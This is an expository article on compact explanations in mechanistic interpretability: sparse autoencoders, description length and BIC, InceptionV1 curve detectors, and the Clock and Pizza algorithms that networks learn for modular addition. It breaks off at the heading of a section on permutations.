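# Explaining neural network features with few parameters, and whether the explanation is unique

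## What a compact explanation is and when it is unique

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, often millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can understand the computation just by reading them. Researchers therefore look for a compact explanation, which is a description that can replace part of the network and uses far fewer numbers than that part. It may be a curve with a few fitted parameters, a short list of frequencies, a set of directions, or a small subset of the network's connections.

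Such a description can fail by fitting badly, which is easy to notice. It can also fail despite fitting well, if a description with different content fits equally well. This is harder to notice because nobody may have looked for an alternative.

### Activations, features and superposition

Each layer of a neural network takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced and computes a new list, called the layer's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the input as a⁽⁰⁾ = x and each later layer's activations as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where f⁽ˡ⁾ is the function layer l computes. A layer with m units, or neurons, thus turns every input into a point in m-dimensional space.

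A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally: that a text is in French, say, or mentions a dog. In the usual model each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activation vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here w_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is its value on the current input. This is an assumption about trained networks, and it does not always hold in this simple form; for example, some features vary along a curve.

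A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, works through the smallest case. Two features, each present (1) or absent (0) independently with probability p, share one neuron, whose activation is h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that takes a positive h for the first feature and a negative h for the second is wrong only when both are present, because then h = 0 and both look absent. This happens with probability p². When p is 5%, this decoder recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. Features can therefore share a neuron with little error if they are rare and the decoder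 is nonlinear.

Superposition is one of several reasons why a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Suppose two features are stored along perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. A neuron that responds to several features is therefore weak evidence for superposition, and better evidence that neurons are the wrong units for an explanation.

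### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

The standard tool for finding feature directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on stored activations of the network they are studying. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where the ReLU function sets negative entries to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent. The decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum with one direction per latent, x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. These directions are the atoms, and together they make up the dictionary. Training minimises

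‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_D|)

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error and the sum of absolute values is a sparsity penalty, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any one input. What the researcher would really like to limit is L0, the average number of latents active on one input, but a count has no useful gradient to train on, so the sum of absolute values stands in for it. The substitute has a side effect, since it also shrinks the latents that stay active. A top-k rule avoids this: the encoder keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero, and training can then minimise reconstruction error without the penalty.

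An SAE describes what a layer holds. To describe a computation, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of units and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. They test a candidate by ablation, removing or suppressing part of the network to see whether the output changes. They can ablate the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears, or ablate everything else and check that it survives. Setting a unit to zero can give a different result from setting it to its average value. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a successful ablation establishes an effect for that kind of ablation on those prompts. Another subset might have passed the same test, and in a very small network researchers can list every subset that does.

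### Three ways of being compact

"Compact" means something different for each of these objects. A compact fitted curve has few parameters overall, a compact SAE has few components active per input, and a compact circuit has few units left after the rest are removed.

These counts can differ greatly. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) considers an openly available SAE for one layer of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The layer has 768 activations and the SAE has 25,000 latents, of which about 65 are active on a given token (a word or piece of a word). The list of active latents is short, but the dictionary that defines them contains 25,000 × 768 numbers, or 19.2 million, not counting the encoder. Similarly, a circuit may consist of only a dozen units while the weights between them remain as unexplained as before.

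*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists three more general measures of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation posits, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures may rank the same explanations differently. Counting entities is also problematic because someone has to decide what one entity is, and a very complicated object counts as much as a trivial one.

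### Harmless differences and rival explanations

An explanation is identifiable if the data, together with the stated assumptions, fix it up to differences that researchers have declared harmless in advance. Joshi and colleagues express this through an equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that no available interaction with the model can tell apart. A harmless symmetry is a change that moves from one member of the class to another without altering the content. Renumbering the latents of an SAE is one. Doubling an atom and halving its latent is another, since the product stays the same. (The sparsity penalty does notice that change, which is why researchers often fix every atom's length at one. Otherwise training could evade the penalty by stretching the atoms.)

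Arithmetic gives a cleaner example. The integers modulo 7 are the remainders 0 to 6, with 7 counting as 0 again. A cosine of frequency k on them is cos(2πkn/7). For n = 0, 1, …, 6 the cosine of frequency 2 takes the values 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90 and −0.22. The cosine of frequency 5 takes exactly the same seven values. This is because 5 = 7 − 2, so that

2π·5n/7 = 2πn − 2π·2n/7

and a whole number of turns changes nothing, while an angle and its negative have the same cosine. No measurement on the seven remainders can favour frequency 2 over frequency 5. Nor does anything hang on the choice, because on these inputs the two formulas are one function with two names, and a convention (quote only frequencies 1 to 3) settles it. Had the input been a continuous quantity, the difference would have been real: at n = ½ frequency 2 gives 0.62 and frequency 5 gives −0.62. So whether a difference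 is harmless depends on which inputs the explanation is supposed to cover.

Compare a layer with two neurons and an activation of (1, 1). One dictionary has the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and under it two features are present, each at strength 1. Another dictionary has an atom pointing along the diagonal, and under it a single feature is present at strength 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly. More generally, for any invertible matrix R,

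Wz = (WR)(R⁻¹z)

so a good fit alone can never single out the dictionary W. When R merely reorders or rescales, the two versions agree about everything that matters. When R mixes the features together, they are rival explanations, and something other than fit has to decide between them. Sparsity over the whole dataset is the usual candidate. Mathematicians have proved that certain assumptions about hidden sources and dictionaries make the answer unique, but Shi and colleagues stress that such a theorem applies to a network only if its activations meet the assumptions, or if a further result covers the violation. A latent with a recognisable label is no evidence that they do.

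Rival explanations like these occur in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and gave apparently valid but inconsistent mechanistic explanations of the same model. More kinds of test can help distinguish between rivals. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. For networks, interventions often provide the additional test.

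It helps to be exact about how much someone is claiming. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature:

1. Representation: some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a predictor that has no access to them.
2. Accessibility: a decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy.
3. Identification: a method recovers the direction itself, up to order, sign and scale.
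4. Functional substitution: the network behaves as before when its activations give way to the reconstruction.
5. Causal deployment: intervening on the feature changes the behaviour through the pathway claimed.
6. Mechanistic faithfulness: the account predicts the results of interventions that played no part in fitting it.

These levels form a ladder only loosely, since meeting a higher one need not imply meeting those below it. A feature's value can be readable (level 2) while its direction stays undetermined (level 3), and a substitute can preserve behaviour (level 4) but fail at level 6 because it computes that behaviour differently. Uniqueness belongs to level 3. Reconstruction scores bear mainly on levels 2 and 4, so caution is warranted when a paper uses a high score to support claims about "the" features of a model. In one result the survey cites, SAEs whose directions barely move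 from their random starting points come close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### What an extra parameter costs

The minimum description length principle is a way to compare explanations that differ in both size and fit, by measuring both in bits. The data is sent as a message that describes the model and then whatever the model leaves unexplained, and the best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) writes the length of this two-part code as the minimum over parameters θ of L(θ) − log Q_θ(y|x), where L(θ) is the length of the model's description and −log Q_θ(y|x) is the length of the code for the data y given x and the model.

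Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the idea to SAEs. Each active latent requires a value and a label identifying it, so a token takes at most about L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits, with D latents in the dictionary and B bits per value. For the GPT-2 example, with B = 7, this is 1,405 bits, compared with 7 × 768 = 5,376 for the raw activations. The comparison slightly favors the SAE, because it recovers 93% of the variance while the raw activations are exact.

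They also consider an absurdly sparse dictionary, with one atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that L0 is 1. They report that it needs 13,993 bits per token, but their formula gives about 2,006, which is 7 plus 128 × log₂ 50,257 (the size of GPT-2's vocabulary). They seem to have multiplied by 7 instead of adding it. After the correction, the SAE still needs fewer bits per token than this dictionary, but the dictionary now needs fewer than the raw activations. Its main problem is its size, since the receiver needs the dictionary too. The real SAE's dictionary has 19.2 million numbers, and at eight bits each, the SAE saves enough bits to offset sending them after roughly 39,000 tokens.

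Measuring length in bits also lets us compare explanations of different shapes. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with dictionaries built from small blocks of directions, using activations from the vision model DINOv3. At a fixed level of error, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, so a single direction may be too small a unit, at least for that model.

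For fitted curves there is a ready-made formula, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). If the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, it is, up to a constant,

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where n is the number of data points, RSS the sum of squared errors and k the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better. Shen and González (2021), in *Bayesian Information Criterion for Linear Mixed-effects Models*, derive the penalty from an average of the model's fit over all its parameter values. With n independent observations, the region of parameter values that fit well narrows roughly as 1/√n in each of k directions. Its volume therefore shrinks as n to the power −k/2, and minus twice the logarithm of that is k ln n. In coding terms a parameter costs half of log₂ n bits, because n observations justify stating it only to a precision of about 1/√n.

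Suppose n = 100 and one curve has six more parameters than another. Its penalty is then higher by 6 ln 100, or about 27.6. The richer curve is preferred only if n ln(RSS₁/RSS₂) exceeds that amount, where RSS₁ is the squared error of the simpler curve and RSS₂ is that of the richer one. So ln(RSS₁/RSS₂) must be above 0.276, and RSS₂ must be below 0.759 times RSS₁, a reduction in squared error of about 24%. *Two-Parameter Characterization of Chromosome-Scale Recombination Rate* (2009), a genetics paper, uses the same comparison for one extra parameter.

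With 10,000 data points, the same six parameters need to cut the mean squared error by only 0.55%. Chung, Zacharia and Guan (2026), in *An information-based model selection criterion for data-driven model discovery*, object that the penalty becomes negligible next to the fit as the number of data points, n, grows. This matters for networks because a researcher can run as many inputs as she likes. Their alternative, n ln(error × k), where k is the number of parameters, makes the required improvement independent of n. Going from four parameters to ten would always require a 60% cut in error. In their tests, this criterion recovered known equations from simulated data much more reliably than BIC did. However, they derive it by requiring that error and parameter count enter the formula symmetrically, which probability theory does not require.

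BIC is also only a guide here because activations from similar prompts are not independent samples. If the 100 data points were 20 distinct ones, each copied five times, the proper n would be 20 and the required cut would rise from 24% to 59%. Prompts that share a template fall between independent samples and exact copies. Shen and González replace n with an effective sample size for this reason, and *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (2022) reports simulation evidence that the right n can differ between parameters of the same model. The right n may be the number of clusters for an effect that varies between clusters, and the full sample size for one that varies within them.

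The true model may also be missing from the list. Given enough data, BIC picks the true model with near certainty, but *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) states that this holds only if that model is among the candidates. *CWITools* (2020), which describes software for astronomical instruments, notes that it would be misleading to call an absorption line Gaussian after comparing a Gaussian only with a flat background. Likewise, finding that a helix fits better than a straight line doesn't show that the helix is the true model.

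Counting parameters becomes doubtful when the parameters are the network's own weights. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) note in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that the classical theory assumes a one-to-one map from parameters to predictions. Networks violate this assumption because many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. The paper's version of the theory replaces k/2 with the learning coefficient, which reflects how many settings do equally well.

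Any such criterion gives the same score to two explanations with the same k and the same RSS, even if they disagree about the mechanism. The cosines of frequency 2 and frequency 5, for example, score equally. To assess a compact explanation of a network, we therefore need to know how many numbers it needs, including the dictionary, how much of the activations or the behaviour it recovers, and what else fits equally well, apart from versions that differ only by harmless symmetries.

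## Curve detectors described by orientation and radius

One of the earliest detailed attempts at a compact explanation concerned ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, meaning each layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a neuron has a separate activation at each position. It learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories such as dog breeds. Although nobody trained it to find curves, a team at OpenAI that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata reported in 2020 that ten neurons in its mixed3b layer respond to curved lines and edges, each at its own orientation.

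*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explains why the team chose curve detectors as an example. Most researchers accept that vision networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain detectors for ears or faces, and curve detectors fall in between. Curves are also easy to draw artificially, and only a few layers separate these neurons from the pixels, so the team could trace the connections all the way back. The team spent months studying these neurons, although they had expected it to take a week.

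### Measuring the response

The proposed explanation is that two numbers, a curve's orientation and radius, largely determine how strongly each neuron fires. Researchers tested this by drawing artificial curves, systematically varying the two numbers, and recording the activation for each combination.

The best curves raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images. Orientation mattered much more than radius. The neurons respond most to radii of around 60 pixels but tolerate a wide range, and even a straight edge (a curve of infinite radius) produces a partial response within a narrow band of orientations. Tight curves excite a neuron over a wider band because a tight arc contains more orientations. Colour and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. When the team rounded off sharp angles step by step, the activation rose, which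 is evidence against the idea that having the right orientation is enough.

Still, orientation and radius do not determine the response exactly. Barely perceptible shifts in either one sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations. Small lines perpendicular to the curve also raise the activation somewhat, as does a difference in colour between the curve's two sides. The team presented its measurements as heat maps and tuning curves (plots of activation against orientation) and did not fit a formula to them, so there is no percentage of variance explained to compare with the other cases.

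Cammarata sorted over 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. When the neuron he was studying fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve. But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Images with curves or imperfect curves account for 55% of its total activation. Cammarata's team attributes the rest to noisy images and to faint curves that he overlooked, and supports this with pictures of what made the neuron fire. Those pictures are derived from the neuron's own incoming weights, so they are a poor independent check on whether a curve was there. The description by orientation and radius is therefore well supported for strong responses, but less so for the many weak ones.

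### From lines to curves

The weights show how the network computes this response. A curve detector in mixed3b multiplies each activation in a 5×5 patch of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and sets the total to zero if it is negative. It therefore has 25 weights for each neuron in the previous layer, which can be displayed as a 5×5 image.

The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues plotted the weights from one of these to a full detector of the same orientation and found that the positive weights formed an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. The early detector therefore adds to the full detector's input wherever it fires along the path a full curve would take. An early detector for the opposite orientation has negative weights along that path.

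Suppose, to simplify, that the arc crosses five positions, with a weight of +1 at each for the matching early detector and −1 for the opposite one. A complete arc scores 5, an arc that breaks off after two positions scores 2, and an arc bending the other way scores −5, which becomes 0. This would help explain why the detectors in mixed3b do not respond to curves facing the opposite way, while the early detectors respond to them weakly.

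The first layers contain Gabor filters, which respond to short edges at a given angle. Later neurons combine these into rough line detectors, then into cleaner line detectors and early curve detectors. The full curve detectors take input from both.

Olah and colleagues say they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. They also note that the network computes the 5×5 step in two stages, first compressing the previous layer's activations into fewer channels and then applying the 5×5 weights. The plotted weights are the product of the two stages and ignore a ReLU between them, so even a perfect reading of the plot would only approximate the computation.

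### One weight pattern, rotated

What makes the family compact is that its members are roughly rotated copies of each other. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, express this with the mathematical notion of equivariance. Let f(x) be the list of the ten detectors' activations at one position of an image x. Then, approximately,

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

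where g on the left rotates the image about that position and g on the right reorders the list. In other words, turning the picture has the same effect as renaming the detectors. The team checked this by rotating photographs that excite one detector. As its activation faded, the detector for the next orientation began to fire.

The tuning curves look roughly like Gaussian bumps. If the copies were exact, one shared height, one shared width and ten preferred orientations would describe the family at a fixed radius. That is 12 numbers, whereas ten separately fitted bumps would need 30. The BIC could help settle whether the ten detectors share a height and a width, though the team did not pose the question in that form.

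The same saving applies to the weights. Exact copies would satisfy

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where W(a → b) is the weight from neuron a to neuron b and T rotates both. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four detectors at 90-degree intervals and the four early detectors that feed them. That makes 16 patches of 25 weights, or 400 numbers. Under exact symmetry, the four patches leading to one detector would determine the other twelve, leaving 100.

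They chose these four because their weights are clean and their spacing is even. A square grid of weights maps onto itself only under quarter turns, so detectors can be exact rotated copies only if their orientations differ by a multiple of 90 degrees, as these four do. Ten equally spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart, with no two differing by 90 degrees. The real ten include these four, so they must be unevenly spaced, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some families have "holes" where a copy is missing.

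They also trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it learned curve detectors. Curve detectors also appeared in three other image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network), although *Zoom In* calls this evidence anecdotal. These findings make it less likely that the family is an accident of one training run, but they don't show how exact InceptionV1's copies are.

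### A curve detector written by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built curve detectors without training. In the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah calls this a "clean room" reimplementation because the researchers worked from their understanding of the algorithm instead of copying the weights. A small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers.

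*200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems for interpretability researchers, puts the reverse-engineered circuit at roughly 50,000 parameters. The replacement is itself a network of some size, but fewer independent decisions determine its weights, and these are what should be counted. A rule such as "draw this arc, then rotate it" sets many weights at once. At eight bits per weight or character, 50,000 weights take 400,000 bits, while a program of 5,000 characters would take 40,000. The program length is only an illustration, as Olah's slides do not give the actual length. The full description length would also count the program's errors.

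Cammarata and colleagues compared the artificial neurons with the natural ones on drawn curves, and report that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. They also inserted the artificial neurons into InceptionV1, which, according to *200 COP in MI*, "(mostly)" recovered its original performance. How impressive this is depends on how much performance the network loses when the curve neurons are deleted, because if it loses little, even a crude replacement would recover most of the original performance.

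The replacement program lacked the original's robustness to colour and texture. In InceptionV1, shape-detecting neurons take in more information about texture and appearance with each layer. Some of the 50,000 parameters presumably serve that purpose, so the program is shorter partly because it does less.

### Same behaviour or same algorithm

Two networks can have matching tuning curves but use different algorithms. The drawn curves used to measure tuning vary in only a few respects, so two quite different functions can agree on all of them. For example, a detector could skip the intermediate stages and apply one large arc-shaped template to the pixels. For black arcs on a white background, its response would also peak at the right orientation and radius and fall away on either side. White arcs on black would reveal the difference, because the template's response would change sign.

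The case for the hand-built circuit is stronger than this comparison suggests, because its algorithm comes from InceptionV1's weights and was not fitted to the responses. Those weights also show that the template detector is wrong, since the intermediate lines and early curves are visible in them. As one would expect, later neurons combine the curve detectors to detect circles and spirals. This is good evidence for the broad outline, in which matching early curves excite a curve detector and opposite ones inhibit it. The evidence doesn't extend to the smaller weights, which could matter collectively even if each one is negligible.

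Inserting the replacement tests what Shi and colleagues call functional substitution, but not mechanistic faithfulness. *Zoom In* sets a standard closer to mechanistic faithfulness, that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Olah reports such a result for a different circuit, in which removing a detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

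*Interpreting Algorithmic Problems*, another list of research questions, proposes causal scrubbing for the curve circuit. This test replaces activations inside the network with activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is correct, the output should barely change. According to the list, extending the method to images would take considerable conceptual work because it is harder to control the input precisely. Researchers would need, for example, pairs of photographs that share a curve at the same place and orientation but have nothing else in common.

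### The missing orientations

The original plot of the ten detectors' responses around the circle has puzzling gaps, two large ones at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team pointed out that some other neurons, which it called double curve detectors, respond to two orientations and help fill the gaps. Olah also raised the possibility that researchers never notice some features because each is only a small part of many neurons.

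In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network. For mixed3b, she used only the branch where curve detectors are concentrated and gave the autoencoder eight times as many latents as there were activations. She showed the network the same kind of drawn curves. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at orientations that no neuron responded to.

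Double curve neuron 359 split mainly into three latents, one for each of its two orientations and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a heavier sparsity penalty. The maximum activation of the latent for both orientations fell, and those of the two single-orientation latents rose. This fits her suspicion but is weak evidence about the network, because the penalty discourages using two latents where one would do and so would push the activations in this direction anyway. She describes the study as a very early report and believes its examples are representative, but has not shown this systematically.

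Her results undermine the idea that ten neurons make up the family. They do not supply a new number of members, though, and simple trigonometry shows why. Imagine two neurons whose responses to a curve at angle θ are cos θ and cos(θ − 60°). Their sum is

cos θ + cos(θ − 60°) = 1.73 cos(θ − 30°)

which is a detector for 30 degrees, an orientation that neither neuron has as its peak. A different weighting gives 20 degrees or 45. Finding a direction for a missing orientation is therefore not enough to show that the network stores a separate feature there.

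Real curve neurons have narrower responses than a cosine, falling to nearly zero about 45 degrees from their peak. In the middle of a gap wider than 90 degrees, neither neighbour would fire, so other neurons would have to carry the information. The neurons that contribute to the new direction determine which of these explanations applies in a given gap.

A list of curve detectors drawn from one branch, or even one layer, may also be incomplete. After training autoencoders on all branches of mixed3b together, Gorton found that no feature lay entirely within the branch she had first studied. Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in that branch, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reported examples of superposition across layers in the same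 network.

We can treat orientation as continuous instead of listing more detectors. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the layer's activations trace out a closed loop, and each detector, whether a neuron or a latent, responds to a stretch of it. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues more generally that single autoencoder directions capture only part of such curved structures. In this continuous description, one angle locates a curve on the loop, and the number of detectors reflects how finely a researcher, or the network, has divided the loop.

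## Modular addition explained by a handful of frequencies

Closed loops also appear in networks that learn arithmetic. These networks are easier to study than InceptionV1 because every input has a known right answer, and there are few enough inputs to try them all. The task is modular addition, in which the network takes two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2.

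Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task with p = 113. In a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, attention heads move information between positions in the input, and a layer of neurons then processes the result. This one has four heads, 512 neurons and, judging by its dimensions, roughly 227,000 weights. For each pair, it computes 113 scores, called logits, and answers with the number that has the highest logit.

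The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those, but it took about 10,000 passes through them to get the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking". Memorised answers don't help with new pairs, so the network must have learned a general method.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues' explanation is that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Let w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is the frequency. The network looks up a list of numbers for each input, its embedding, which contains cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few values of k. At each frequency, this places a on a circle. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs:

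cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights compare the result with each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this last step is only a weighted sum. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the results, so that the logit for c is approximately

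Σ α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where α_k is the weight of frequency k. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, out of 56 distinct ones. (As in the example modulo 7, k and 113 − k give the same cosine.) Five frequencies and five weights make ten numbers, and with them the formula explains 95% of the variance of about 1.44 million logits.

The team also checked the intermediate steps. The output weights use ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Along each direction, the predicted wave in a + b explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a second-degree polynomial in sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. Replacing those neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. But together these polynomials need several thousand coefficients, so the ten numbers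 compactly explain the network's outputs, but not everything inside it.

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, while the trained network's test loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Keeping only the key-frequency parts of the logits reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations instead raised it to 5.27, worse than uniform guessing. Four networks trained from other random seeds gave similar results.

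This is strong evidence that the network relies on these frequencies. The improvement also shows that the formula isn't exact, since the network's logits contain something else that slightly worsens its performance. The fit also varied between networks. For one trained on 80% of the pairs, two key frequencies explained only 64% of the variance of the logits, although its test loss was also tiny.

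Nanda and colleagues then applied the explanation to earlier stages of training. Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the test loss hardly changed, but removing the key frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training pairs. The network was therefore building the general method well before its test results improved. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the most complete demonstration of tracking a mechanism this way during training, and still summarises the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities.

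### Why one frequency is not enough

In principle, a single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest logit. With p = 7 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next best scores 0.62, a gap of 0.38. With p = 113, the next best scores cos(2π/113) = 0.9985, so the gap is only about 0.0015.

Choosing a different frequency doesn't help. Because 113 is prime, every frequency produces the same 113 values in a different order. At frequency 14, for example, the wrong answers with the closest values are 8 away from the right answer, since 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a full cycle. The network could multiply the cosine by several thousand to widen the gap, but that requires large weights, which training penalised.

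Adding a second frequency separates the right answer from the wrong ones much better, because a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one at one frequency can score far lower at another. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two scores nearly cancel. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.59. The gap is therefore about 2.41, up from 0.0015 with one frequency.

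McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, work out how many frequencies are needed in general. Suppose m frequencies are chosen at random and weighted equally. They prove that if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then, with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm. Take p = 113, ρ = ½ and δ = 0.1. The right-hand side is 3.9, so four random frequencies have at least an even chance of producing a lead above 0.4. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. The number of frequencies therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of p, whereas a table of all the answers grows with p².

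McCracken and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use all of the roughly p/2 possible frequencies. Adding a learned embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, but they say they do not know why.

For a given network, the list of frequencies is unique as long as the explanation is a sum of such cosines. Cosines of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the 113 remainders, so the logits determine the best-fitting weight of each one. But the task does not determine which frequencies a network will use. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, one seed gave 2, 9, 19 and 31, while another gave 40, 44 and 53. The list also doesn't explain how the network computes a wave in a + b from separate waves in a and b, and researchers have proposed rival accounts of that step.

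### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with p = 59. They call the algorithm described above the Clock because it adds angles, which is how one adds hours on a clock face. Some of their networks instead used an algorithm they call the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle.

On a clock face, the midpoint between 0 and 1 lies in the direction of 15 degrees. The numbers 6 and 7 have the same sum modulo 12, and their midpoint lies in exactly the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. In general the midpoint is

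cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network has to work out which line a midpoint is on and ignore the side. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and setting t = w(a + b)/2 gives the required wave in a + b. Absolute values are easy for ReLU neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The Clock needs to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, which attention heads can do.

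The two algorithms produce different logits:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Because of the extra factor, the Pizza algorithm strongly favours the correct answer when a and b are close together on the circle, but is useless when they are opposite. On a clock face, for example, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have different sums but the same midpoint, the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish them. Using several frequencies also solves this problem, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

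Zhong and colleagues compared a network with standard attention to one whose attention weights they fixed at a constant, so that the second network could not use them to multiply. Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the two embeddings have the same effect on a logit, as the Pizza algorithm implies. Distance irrelevance is low if the right answer's logit depends mainly on a − b. The team also kept only the six largest components of the embeddings, which form three circles, and deleted the rest.

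| Test | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

"The Clock and the Pizza" keeps one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and fits both formulas to the resulting logits. The Pizza formula explains about 99.2% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%, which leaves about thirty times as much unexplained. Both formulas have the same number of parameters, so a criterion like BIC favors the better fit. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have looked like a good fit. The Pizza formula is the Clock formula multiplied by a factor that is never negative, so the two never have opposite signs. The Clock formula would therefore explain about 80% of the variance even for a network that followed the Pizza formula exactly.

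So far the two accounts concern different networks. The standard-attention network, which resembles the one Nanda and colleagues studied, was a Clock. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously, they found a fairly sharp boundary, with Pizzas below it and Clocks above it. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become Clocks. But standard attention does not always produce a Clock. After several tries with a much wider network, they obtained one that met their definition of a Pizza. They also think that a single network could use the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others.

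Many networks fit neither the Clock nor the Pizza description. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers, and about 6% to 12% of their deeper ones, passed a test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circular arrangement of embeddings and output weights a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The test was strict, since it required each of the four largest components of the embeddings to be almost a pure wave, and a network that mixed two frequencies in one component would also fail. Even so, results about Clocks and Pizzas apply to a selected group of networks.

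### Permutations as matrices or as cosets

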